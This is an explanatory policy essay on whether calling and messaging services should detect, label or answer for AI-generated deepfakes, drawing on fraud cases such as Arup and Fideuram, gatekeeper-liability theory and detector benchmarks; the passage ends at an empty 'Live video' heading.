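# Should messaging and calling services have to detect or label AI-generated media?

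## What does a calling or messaging service do with the media that passes through it?

Synthetic media are sounds, images or videos that someone has generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Many are harmless, such as a dubbed film or an artificial voice for a patient who has lost their own. Deepfakes are synthetic media that make a real person seem to say or do something they did not. Criminals use them to impersonate company directors, lawyers and government ministers, often in phone calls, video calls or private messages. The company that carries the call or message has usually had no part in making the fake. It runs a communication service, such as WhatsApp, Signal, Zoom or a phone network, which carries calls or messages between its users and the people they choose to contact.

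Some governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce and large platforms to show those marks to users. People disagree about whether private calling and messaging services should do similar work, or more. Much of the disagreement depends on what these services can see and when.

### The path of a cloned voice

A fraudster who wants to phone a finance director in the voice of the company's lawyer first needs a recording of the lawyer, such as a conference talk on YouTube. A voice-cloning tool then produces new speech in that voice, either from typed text or by converting the fraudster's own speech as they talk. If the tool is a commercial web service, its maker can refuse the request, keep a record of it, or hide a watermark (a machine-readable signal) in the audio itself. If the fraudster runs a downloaded model on their own computer, nobody else controls this step.

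The voice then has to get into the sender's device. A finished clip can be sent as a voice message or an attachment, like any other file. For a live call, the fraudster feeds the voice through a virtual microphone, a program that the calling app treats as a physical microphone. Virtual cameras work the same way for faces. The fraudster has only partial control of the device, because the calling company wrote the app. Apple or Google, whose operating systems run on nearly all smartphones, also decide what apps may do there, such as whether one app may listen to another's call. The app compresses the sound, discarding detail that listeners will hardly notice, splits it into packets that each hold a small fraction of a second, encrypts them and sends them.

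The service's servers sit between the sender and the receiver. They pass the packets on or, for a message, hold them until the receiver comes online. With an app such as WhatsApp, one company runs all of these servers. Several companies may carry an ordinary phone call, including the caller's phone company, the receiver's, and often others in between, and none of them controls the full route.

Finally, the receiver's device decrypts the packets and plays the sound. The receiver controls this device, again together with the makers of the app and the operating system. It is the last place where a warning could reach the finance director before any money moves.

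An app company can handle media both on its servers and in its app on each user's device. A phone company can usually do so only in its network, because the program that dials and answers calls generally comes with the handset.

### How services differ

A program can examine a stored file from beginning to end, the file can carry a record of its origin, and the receiver can keep it and hand it to the police. A live call is a stream of fragments, so software has to judge it while the conversation is going on. There is no file to carry a record of origin, and nothing of the call survives unless somebody records it.

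Phone networks and internet apps also differ in how they identify people and in sound quality. A phone network identifies callers by number, which fraudsters have long known how to falsify. An app identifies them by account, which the company has usually tied to a phone number or email address, but users pick their own displayed name and picture. Traditional phone lines carry only the frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the traces that might reveal a synthetic voice and makes detection harder.

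Audience size also matters because a message to one person resembles a letter, while a public channel with a million subscribers is closer to a broadcaster. A large group chat is somewhere between them. Lawmakers have tried to draw this line. *AB 2713* (2026), a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of a bill to amend the state's AI transparency law, sets out the existing definition of a "large online platform". The definition covers public-facing social media, file-sharing and "mass messaging" platforms, along with search engines, that distribute content to people who did not create it and that had more than two million monthly users. It excludes telecommunications services and broadband providers. The statute may therefore cover a cloned voice sent as a clip through a big messaging platform, but it does not cover the same voice on a phone line. The words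 "public-facing" leave some doubt about whether it covers private chats, even on the big apps.

The most important difference between services is whether the company can read what it carries. Nearly all services encrypt traffic between the user's device and their own servers, which keeps out eavesdroppers on the network. But if the company holds the keys, it can decrypt the content when it reaches the server. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people communicating can decrypt it.

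Two phones can agree on a secret even when a company relays everything they send each other. In the classic method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, the phones share two public numbers, a large prime *p* and another number *g*. The first phone picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The second picks a secret number *b* and sends gᵇ mod p. Each phone raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. If the numbers are large and suitably chosen, the company has no practical way to work out *a* or *b* from what it relays, and without one of them it cannot compute the shared value. The phones derive keys from that value and encrypt their messages with them. Signal and WhatsApp use a more elaborate version of this exchange and change the keys constantly. When a user sends a photograph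 or a voice clip, the phone encrypts the file with a fresh key, uploads the encrypted file to the company's server, and sends the key to the receiver inside an encrypted message.

The company still learns a fair amount. It knows which account sent something and can generally see when, to whom and how large it was. Services differ in how much of this they keep, and Signal keeps very little. The company may also notice that a week-old account has contacted two hundred strangers. It learns the content if a user chooses to share it. When someone reports a chat on WhatsApp, the app sends the company the latest messages from it, which the reporting user's phone had already decrypted. Whether the app could run other checks on the sender's or recipient's device is a separate and much more contested question.

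End-to-end encryption guarantees that only the devices at either end can read a conversation. It does not show that a person is who they claim to be, so one of those devices may belong to a fraudster.

| Service | Form of the media | Can the company read or hear it? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone call | Live | Technically yes, though wiretap laws restrict it | One person |
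| Signal or WhatsApp call | Live | No | One person or a group |
| WhatsApp voice message | Stored file | No, unless a user reports it | One person or a group |
| Signal voice message | Stored file | No, even if a user reports it | One person or a group |
| Zoom meeting on default settings | Live | Technically yes; users can switch on end-to-end encryption | Invited participants |
| Public Telegram channel | Stored file | Yes | Anyone who joins |

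### What happened in the documented cases

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. The fullest official account is *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator that June. An employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at his company's UK head office, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Following instructions he received on the call, he authorised transfers of about HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. The company was Arup, a British engineering and design firm, which confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images and said that they had not compromised its internal systems. Fortune put the loss at US$25.6 million over 15 transactions.

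The police have consistently said the footage was pre-recorded. In February 2024, Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance and that the fake participants had no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The June account agrees, and adds that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant messaging. China Daily (2024) similarly described pre-recorded voices and "potentially pre-scripted dialogue".

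Other details are less certain. The Standard, in *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, reported that the fraudsters also held one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff. It is hard to keep up a one-to-one call without answering questions, so those calls may have worked differently even if the group meeting was a recording. Accounts of the footage used to make the fakes also differ. The police first said it came from genuine past online conferences, as RTHK (2024), the city's public broadcaster, reported, and later said it came from public video clips. Recordings of internal meetings would have required some access to the company, whereas anyone can download a YouTube video. According to the early reports, every participant except the victim was fake, while the June account mentions only the impersonated officer. The case was still open in June.

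A calling service receives much the same video stream whether a caller is live or playing a recording through a virtual camera. The person on the other end can test for a recording, though. The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head or to test them with questions, and a recording will fail both tests. A live face-swap is harder to catch that way. In a fraud case against senior staff of a telecommunications company, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants sent an impostor to a departed employee's exit interview. When the human resources department asked for a video call, they allegedly had him use an AI program to wear the employee's face.

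In mid-June 2025, someone impersonated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted by CBS News in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The cable said the impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two people and, in one instance, sent a text message inviting the person to move to Signal. It also said the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals" with AI-generated text and voice to gain access to information or accounts. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune a week after the date of the cable, found no public evidence that the messages had worked on any of the recipients. The department said it was investigating, and public accounts at the time identified neither the culprit nor the tool used.

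Signal is end-to-end encrypted throughout, so its servers carried those voicemails without access to their contents. The recipients' phones held complete audio files that their owners could replay and pass to investigators. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a clean example of a fake that the carrier could not have examined on its servers. It also involved a stored clip, which is the easier kind of media to check at the receiving end.

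A larger theft came in February 2026. Paolo Molesini, chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received what looked like a WhatsApp message from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller then used a cloned voice to pose as a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters reported this account in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The sources said that authorities had recovered about €53 million and that €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The next day, il Giornale reported in *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) that cloned voices and false messages had been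 used against three banks, including Fideuram. The other two cases involved €24 million and €2 million.

US prosecutors describe a larger scheme that followed the same script. In November 2026 they announced charges against three men accused of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. The men were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition is pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). ABC News's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that between July 2024 and February 2026 the defendants mimicked chief executives' voices or images on calls, referred employees to a lawyer at a large international firm, and then impersonated the lawyer too. The alleged losses included $11.6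 million from a British financial technology company and $4.8 million from a Missouri-based hospital system. No court has yet tested these allegations. Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026) adds that some approaches began with messages through DocuSign, the electronic signature service, and that one attempt failed because a New York investment firm's operations department stopped a $2.85 million payment at the last moment.

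Most of these frauds crossed more than one service. The Hong Kong fraudsters used email, video and instant messaging, and the Fideuram callers went from WhatsApp to a phone call. No single service carried the whole deception, and the opening message may have contained no AI-generated media, only a false sender name. Staff at the victims' companies, or at the banks and authorities that Fideuram alerted, limited the damage.

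It is much harder to say how common such cases are. The legislator who prompted the Hong Kong government's reply cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in the first quarter of 2024. The police, who had kept separate figures since 2023, had recorded three cases in total by the end of May 2024. Victims can only report fakes they notice, so the police figure is probably too low, but it does not support the study's rate of growth.

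AI-generated media also causes harms other than fraud. The California committee's staff cite press reports of schoolboys who used "nudification" apps to turn photographs of classmates into fake nudes and shared them in group chats on platforms such as Snapchat and Instagram. The girls suffer even though the recipients may well know the images are fake.

### Six duties

Proposals to give carriers a role in preventing these harms come down to six duties.

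1. Analyse content to detect synthetic media. The service would run a detector on calls or files, on its servers or in its app. For the Arup call this would have meant judging video while the meeting was under way. For the Rubio voicemails only the phones at either end could have done it. The duty is worth no more than the accuracy of the detector.

2. Label synthetic media. Users would see a notice that a voice or image is AI-generated. The service must get that knowledge from somewhere: a detector, the sender's own declaration, or a mark that the generating tool left behind. Fraudsters will not declare anything. A label might have helped Molesini, but it would do very little for a girl whose classmates are passing round a fake nude.

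3. Carry and show provenance data, which is information attached to or embedded in a file that records where it came from and how it was changed. The service would leave this record intact and let the receiver see it. In California, from January 2027, large online platforms must let users inspect such data and must not knowingly strip it. The duty fits files much better than live calls.

4. Verify the sender. The service would check that an account or number belongs to the person it appears to belong to, or at least that a human being is using it. The OECD's *Zoom Partners with World to Combat Deepfake Fraud in Video Meetings* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a voluntary step of the second kind: in April 2026 Zoom joined with World, Sam Altman's biometric identity company, to confirm that meeting participants are human. Proof that a participant is human would not show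 that he is the chief financial officer.

5. Act on reports. After a complaint from a user or the police, the service would remove the material, suspend the account or preserve evidence. By the end of May 2024 the Hong Kong police knew of 21 deepfake clips online that impersonated officials or celebrities, 19 of them through reports from the public, and the platforms took down all 21 at their request. After a phone call there is nothing left to take down, though the carrier can still cut off the number before the fraudster rings someone else.

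6. Pay for losses. The service would reimburse the victim in whole or in part, perhaps alongside the banks that moved the money. This duty requires no access to content, so it could apply to an encrypted app as easily as to a phone company. In the Fideuram case it would first require a decision on how to divide €36 million between WhatsApp, which carried the message, and whichever company carried the lawyer's voice.

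## Why ask the carrier and not the maker, the sender or the receiver?

When somebody steals money with a cloned voice, the law's first answer is to punish the thief. A duty on WhatsApp or a phone company needs a further argument, because the company neither made the fake nor kept the money. The argument has six premises, most of which come from writers on law and economics:

Many people who use deepfakes to harm others stay anonymous, live beyond the reach of the victim's courts, or cannot repay what they took.

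Premise 2: Duties on the makers of AI tools miss freely downloadable models and people who set out to evade the rules.

Premise 3: Receivers cannot reliably protect themselves.

Premise 4: The carrier can prevent some of the harm, because it deals with both parties and sees patterns across many accounts.

Premise 5: The carrier will do too little unless the law makes it do more.

Premise 6: The harm that a duty prevents is worth more than the duty costs, counting the cost to innocent users.

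Conclusion: The law should place a duty on the carrier.

### Do the premises hold?

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, accept that the offender could avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else, because not uploading a deepfake costs nothing, whereas a platform has to pay for software and staff to find it. But offenders often hide or have no money, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them. In one case Spier and Van Loo cite, US prosecutors dropped charges against Russian companies because the defendants had "no exposure to meaningful punishment". Police do catch some impersonators, but the arrests of three men whom US prosecutors charged in November 2026 came months after the last alleged theft.

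The best reason to look beyond the makers of AI tools is probably that a fraudster can choose from tools made all over the world, but has far fewer carriers to choose from, because the victim must already use the service. The case for placing a duty on makers is that they are closest to the fake. In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose that software developers obtain a licence, watermark their output and check that a person has consented before anyone clones that person's voice or face. These steps could work for commercial web services but not for downloaded models, where a skilled user can often switch off the watermark.

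Receivers know things that no company knows, such as whether the chief financial officer normally asks for secret transfers. But they have to judge quickly, often without knowing how good the fakes have become. Spier and Van Loo add that people often ignore disclosures or react in the opposite way from what was intended, which is a reason to doubt that a label would solve the problem.

Carriers do have real advantages, but the evidence for them comes mostly from companies that can read what they host. Spier and Van Loo note that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means. A private messaging service has mainly contact patterns, which reveal little when a fraudster approaches one finance director. Carriers can also spread costs. If two billion WhatsApp users shared the €36 million still missing from the Fideuram theft, each would pay less than two cents.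 But this is an argument for compensating victims rather than for requiring detection or labels, and an insurer or a government could spread the loss just as well.

Whether carriers already have enough reason to act is more disputed. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that firms will invest in safety without liability, because buyers pay more for safer products and avoid dangerous ones. Amazon has quoted their work in court to resist liability for goods that others sell on its site. Spier and Van Loo reply that users cannot see how safe a platform is, and that a firm tends to please the customers closest to leaving, who may care less about safety than the rest. They also argue that social media companies earn money from offenders, who see advertisements and post material that keeps others watching. This last argument applies poorly to private calls, which usually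 have no audience or advertisements.

Their case is strongest for what they call involuntary bystanders, who suffer whether or not they use the service. If a girl's classmates share a fake nude of her in a group chat, leaving the app does not help her, and the app loses no customers by ignoring her. A company that buys a video meeting service, by contrast, can ask for safety features and switch suppliers if it does not get them.

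### What Kraakman and Calabresi require

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave this kind of liability its standard theory. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit the misconduct, and were not its main beneficiaries, but could have prevented it. His gatekeepers were mainly accountants and lawyers, who can stop a client's fraud by refusing to help with it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces the four conditions that Kraakman set:

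- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the offenders cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers have little or no private incentive to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the offenders prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, including the friction that gatekeeping creates between a gatekeeper and the people it serves.

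Deepfake fraud easily meets the condition of seriousness, but reliability is much harder to meet because offenders can switch services. The Fideuram fraudsters moved from WhatsApp to a phone call, and a duty on only one of those services might only have sent them to the other sooner. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation describes the same problem among banks that screen for money laundering. Offenders can choose among banks, so each bank has a reason to adopt visible measures that drive them to its competitors, and total spending rises by more than total crime falls. A duty on carriers would have to cover most of the services a victim uses, or at least those that let strangers contact the victim.

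According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them and administering the rules. The loss should therefore usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Under an older test, named after the judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of a loss without the precaution and *L* is the size of that loss. A court that uses this test has to estimate all three numbers. In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that a court should ask only which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result, and then make that party bear the loss.

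The two theories can give different answers about the same company. Kraakman's conditions mostly concern the gatekeeper, so a video service might meet them if a cheap and reliable detector existed. Calabresi compares everyone involved, so the service would still not be liable if the customer could have prevented the loss more cheaply with a phone call.

Defenders of carrier liability stress that it has precedent. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Offline Antecedents for Platform Liability* notes that the common law has long held a related party liable for someone's wrongs when the wrongdoer is out of reach and that party can control the wrongdoer or limit the damage. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) is more sceptical, arguing that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing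 more cost-effectively than the alternatives do. It says this is very hard to show, and nobody has yet shown it for synthetic media on private calls.

### The carrier as a conduit

Opponents of these duties often compare messaging services to the post, which delivers blackmail notes along with birthday cards and is not expected to read either. American courts applied a similar idea to online services in the 1990s, as Zittrain recounts. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter in its data library, because the court saw the company as a distributor that did not edit what it passed on. In 1995 a court treated Prodigy, which screened its message boards for objectionable material, more like a newspaper, and held it to a stricter standard. The court recognised that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress reversed that result a year later, but any new duty carries the same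 risk, because a messaging company has a reason not to look for scams if looking exposes it to liability.

The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it found that social media companies had not aided an ISIS attack by carrying the group's content. The Court compared them to providers of mobile phones and email. Huang contrasts such outcomes with the treatment of the bank HSBC, which was fined $85 million for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing. So the law can make an intermediary a gatekeeper. The case for treating conversations differently from payments rests on what people lose when someone monitors their conversations. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people behind the gate only as possible wrongdoers and leaves out their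 rights to privacy and free expression.

A carrier also lacks the context to recognise a lie. Zittrain describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence what they do, as an accountant might. To judge whether a video of a finance chief ordering a payment is deceptive, a calling service would need a chaperone's knowledge of the company, its staff and its plans, which it does not have. It can act as a bouncer by suspending an account after a credible complaint or refusing one that fails an identity check.

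Liability may also lead carriers to block too much. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2012), an American digital rights group, argued that liability and filtering duties force intermediaries to monitor users and lead them to block legal content. Copyright offers some evidence. American law gives platforms a safe harbour from liability for what users post if they remove infringing material when they learn of it. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated, and acknowledge that many commentators think platforms remove lawful material to keep their protection. The equivalent mistake on a phone network would be to cut off a genuine call. Because the carrier would be liable if a fake got through, while the two people on the line would bear most of the harm if a genuine call were cut off, the carrier would lean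 towards cutting calls.

Fixed costs would also weigh more heavily on small services. If a detection system cost $10 million a year to build and maintain, a service with two billion users would pay half a cent per user, while one with a million users would pay $10. Laidlaw warns against giving a family blogger the same gatekeeping duties as the BBC, and a similar gap separates a small encrypted messenger from WhatsApp. Exempting services below a certain number of users would solve part of this problem, but it would also show fraudsters which services the rules don't cover. Private enforcement can also give the largest firms too much power. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in making companies police others but warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

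These objections are serious for a duty to analyse private content, which would require the carrier to monitor everyone and judge what it found, but they have much less force against a duty to act on reports. A post office can close a mailbox once it learns that a fraudster has rented it, without ever opening a letter.

### Synthetic does not mean harmful

A detector looks for signs that software produced a voice or a face, but the legal question is whether somebody is deceiving or humiliating another person. As AI becomes part of ordinary calls, a voice or face produced by software is less and less likely to involve either.

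Google Meet can translate a speaker's words into another language in a voice that resembles the speaker's own. Some meeting services offer avatars that look and talk like the user. Noise removal often uses a neural network to estimate which sound is speech and suppress the rest, and some systems also rebuild speech lost in transmission. Background replacement uses a similar network to find the speaker's outline, so most of the picture may be artificial while the face is real. Apple's Personal Voice lets people at risk of losing their speech create a synthetic copy of their voice, which they can use on phone calls. If a carrier warned everyone these users called that the voice was AI-generated, the warning would be accurate but would still harm the users.

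Even a perfect detector of AI-generated media could flag far more harmless calls than fraudulent ones. If one call in ten contained translated speech, an avatar or some other harmless synthetic voice, and one in 100,000 were a deepfake fraud, the detector would flag about 10,000 harmless calls for every fraud. People would soon learn to ignore it. The ratio would get worse as harmless uses spread, unless fraud grew as fast.

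Better detection cannot close this gap, because a chief executive who sends her own avatar to a meeting and a fraudster who sends the same avatar may produce identical video. What differs is who controls the avatar and whether the executive agreed to its use. A service can learn something about that by checking the account, but very little by examining the pixels. Plenty of deception also needs no AI. A fraudster can play a genuine recording out of context, hire a mimic or type a false name above a message.

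Lui and Miglionico's own proposals have this problem. They describe research by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, who distinguish labels about process, such as "AI-generated", from labels about impact, such as "manipulated" or "false", and consider impact labels more effective at changing behaviour. A detector's findings support only the process label. Lui and Miglionico also suggest a warning on messages containing phrases such as "Bitcoin" or "send money". This warning has nothing to do with AI and would probably detect investment fraud better than a search for synthetic faces would, but it would require software to read everyone's messages.

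### Who could have stopped the Hong Kong payments?

The Arup fraud, in which a deepfake video meeting led an employee to transfer about HK$200 million, is a useful test case because several companies had a chance to interrupt it. Police said early on that the employee suspected phishing when the first message arrived, but that the meeting overcame his doubts. Some payment instructions, however, came by instant message after the meeting.

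| Who | Possible step | Cost | Would it have stopped the payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video service | Run a deepfake detector | Computing on every meeting, plus false alarms | Only if it caught the footage and the employee believed the warning |
| Video service | Show that participants had joined from accounts outside the company | Low, and no need to examine the video | Possibly, if they had done so and the employee noticed |
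| Employer | Ring the finance chief on a known number before any large, unusual payment | A few minutes per payment | Almost certainly, if staff followed the rule |
| Bank | Hold large transfers to new recipients and ring a second person at the company | Delays to many genuine payments | Probably, but not if it rang only the deceived employee |

Learned Hand's formula helps to compare these steps. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about US$1.7 million. If only one such payment in 100,000 were fraudulent, the expected loss would be $17 per payment, easily enough to justify the cost of a short phone call. A video service cannot tell which meetings will lead to a transfer, so it would have to check them all. If one meeting in a billion led to a loss the size of Arup's $25.6 million, the expected loss would be about 2.6 cents per meeting. If a false alarm wasted $10 of people's time, even a free detector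 that caught every fraud would do more harm than good once it wrongly flagged more than about one meeting in 400. Nobody knows the true rates, and a higher rate of fraud would strengthen the case for a detector. The employer would still have an advantage, because it can check only the few moments when money is about to leave.

The bank is more like the employer than the video service, since it sees the amount and the recipient. But the payment instruction it receives is genuine, even though a lie prompted it. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's ordinary duty of care did not require it to refuse a payment that its deceived customer had clearly authorised.

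By Calabresi's reasoning, the employer should therefore bear the loss in this case, as it already did. Arup had a strong financial reason to prevent the fraud, and it still lost the money. Internal checks fail when staff believe that an order comes from senior management and must stay secret. At Fideuram, the chairman himself had the finance department send the money. Internal checks can also succeed without a carrier's help, as they did at the New York investment firm that stopped a payment at the last moment.

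The Arup case also gives unusually strong support for leaving the carrier alone. A pensioner who hears a grandson's voice begging for bail money has no finance department or written payment rules. The bank may be able to prevent that loss at the lowest cost, or the phone company may, if it can cheaply tell that the call is not coming from the number it displays. The nudification cases involve no payment to stop, so the girls need help from whichever intermediary can remove the image or suspend the account that sent it.

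### Sharing the loss

Lui and Miglionico propose dividing the victim's loss along what they call the deepfake supply chain, from the person who creates the video through the developer of the software to the social media platform that spreads it. Each would bear a share according to its contribution. Developers and platforms would be liable in negligence if they failed to manage foreseeable risks, for example by not verifying users or authenticating content. The UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid foreseeable harm to their customers, would support this approach.

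The scheme fits a fraudulent investment advertisement on Facebook fairly well but does much less for private calls and messages. Lui and Miglionico leave out WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, which they describe as largely unregulated, and they note that the Arup fraud had a shorter supply chain because it involved no social media platform. Under the scheme, Arup could have sued only an unknown creator and perhaps an unknown developer, whose software may well have had lawful uses. They also acknowledge that courts would struggle to decide how much each party contributed and that victims would carry a heavy burden of proof.

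Other scholars have tried to ease those burdens. Omri Ben-Shahar has suggested that courts divide liability by "safety scores", which would measure how safely each party usually behaves, though Lui and Miglionico point out that nobody has the data to score an anonymous scammer. Spier and Van Loo would consider making a platform prove that its users could have prevented the harm. That would help a pensioner more than a company like Arup, because a video service could fairly argue that Arup should have checked the request with a phone call.

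The hardest question is who pays the fraudster's share. Suppose a court blames a fraudster nobody can find for 80% of a €36 million loss, and the software developer and the messaging service for 10% each. Under proportionate liability, which Lui and Miglionico favour, the victim recovers at most €7.2 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of them, and would naturally pursue the messaging service because it has the most money and is the easiest to find. The service would then pay the full €36 million despite being only 10% to blame.

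Economic theory only partly settles the choice. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. In the model, platform liability is unnecessary if the harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do. If they cannot, the right amount of liability depends on whether interactions need the user's consent, how much of the harm users bear, and whether anyone can observe the platform's efforts to prevent it. Private calls are hard to classify on all three. People choose to answer, but they do so believing a false identity. A deceived employee bears little of the employer's loss, while a deceived pensioner bears all of their own. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a service had made a serious effort to catch fakes, or what such an effort could have achieved.

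## How well can synthetic voices and faces be detected in calls and messages?

A duty to detect synthetic media can only work as well as the detectors do. Some detectors work well on clean recordings from familiar generators, but calls and messages rarely meet those conditions. Error rates have been much higher in tests that more closely resemble real calls and messages.

### Four kinds of check

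Most detectors are classifiers, models that engineers train on many genuine and synthetic recordings to tell the two apart. The detector scores each new clip and flags it if the score passes a threshold the engineers have chosen. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. The share of genuine clips that it flags is its false positive rate.

A voice classifier typically splits audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, and compares the result with patterns from its training. LG Uplus, a South Korean mobile carrier, told reporters that synthesis creates abnormal high frequencies that people cannot hear, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Free AI Phishing Blocker"... LG Uplus Aims for 6 Million ixi-O Users*. Traditional phone lines remove some of those traces, although newer mobile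 calls carry a wider range of frequencies. Face classifiers analyze video frames in a similar way. In a face swap, they may find a seam where software blended the new face into the head, skin with the wrong texture, or flicker between frames.

Other checks compare the picture with the sound. The lips close to make a *p*, *b* or *m*, so software can estimate from the video when the mouth closed and from the audio when it should have closed, then measure how often the two disagree. Trend Micro, a security company, says its mobile product looks for poor synchronisation of sound and picture in video calls, along with unnatural blinking and unusual facial symmetry. A bad connection can also put lips and voice out of step, so the check has to tolerate some mismatch in genuine calls, and it can't be used on voicemails because they have no video.

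A challenge test asks the caller to do something that a generator handles badly, such as turning the head to an unusual angle or passing a hand in front of the face. A recording cannot respond to the request. A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, but it has to redraw the face within a fraction of a second, and errors tend to show.

Software can also check whether the video comes from a physical camera. InsiderPH's *Deepfake scams push firms to tighten identity verification* (2026) reported that iProov, a biometric identity company, launched a meeting tool in May 2026 that does this while analysing the images, and shows the host a red, amber or green status. In principle, the camera check works equally well against crude and flawless deepfakes. But many people use virtual cameras for innocent reasons, such as appearing in front of a presentation, and the evidence comes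 from a computer that the sender controls, so the sender may be able to falsify it.

People who set out to evade detectors can defeat even good ones, according to robustness studies that *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites.

### New generators

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

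Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media that year, gave an early sign that detectors do worse in the field than in the laboratory. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Poor tuning was part of the problem. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one simple open model's accuracy on the collection's images to 81%, 18 points above its first reported result and just short of the best commercial detector's 82%.

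Detectors also did poorly in later tests. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images with up-to-date tools. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%. Ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement, which many apps apply to photographs, made performance significantly worse.

The most recent large test of video detection is *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine published detectors on 271 genuine and 2,420 synthetic clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The synthetic clips came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. Their AUCs ranged from 76% to 94% on Celeb-DF++, a test set built mostly from face swaps and animated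 faces, but from 44% to 70% on DF26. The detector that scored 94% on Celeb-DF++ scored 50% on DF26, no better than guessing.

The best of the nine detectors on DF26 had an equal error rate of 35.9%. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it would have missed 35.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the genuine clips.

Results also varied widely between generators. One detector had an AUC of 93% on clips that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 had made from text, but 42% and 57% on two sets from Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. An AUC of 42% means that the detector tended to rate the fakes as slightly more genuine than the real clips. A calling service cannot choose which generator a fraudster will use, so a detector's average score across generators may be a poor guide to how well it will work in a particular fraud.

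Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on clips from one of the newer generators and tested it on types of scene that were not in its training data. Its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on clips from Grok Imagine and from 77% to 96% on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, but fell from 87% to 67% on some clips from LTX 2.3, an open model. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 itself lowered the average across all generators. The researchers blame much of the failure on old training data. A company that retrains on new fakes should therefore do better than these nine detectors, but it would have to keep collecting them, and each update might make its detector worse on other kinds of clip.

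Detectors can also score well by picking up accidental features of a test set. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to this problem, called shortcut learning. If all the fakes in a collection had the same resolution, for instance, a detector could score highly by checking the resolution.

DF26 is a limited guide to detection on calls. Its clips have no sound, have not passed through a calling app, and show entirely synthetic scenes, whereas a fraudster on a live call may swap only a face.

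### Live video

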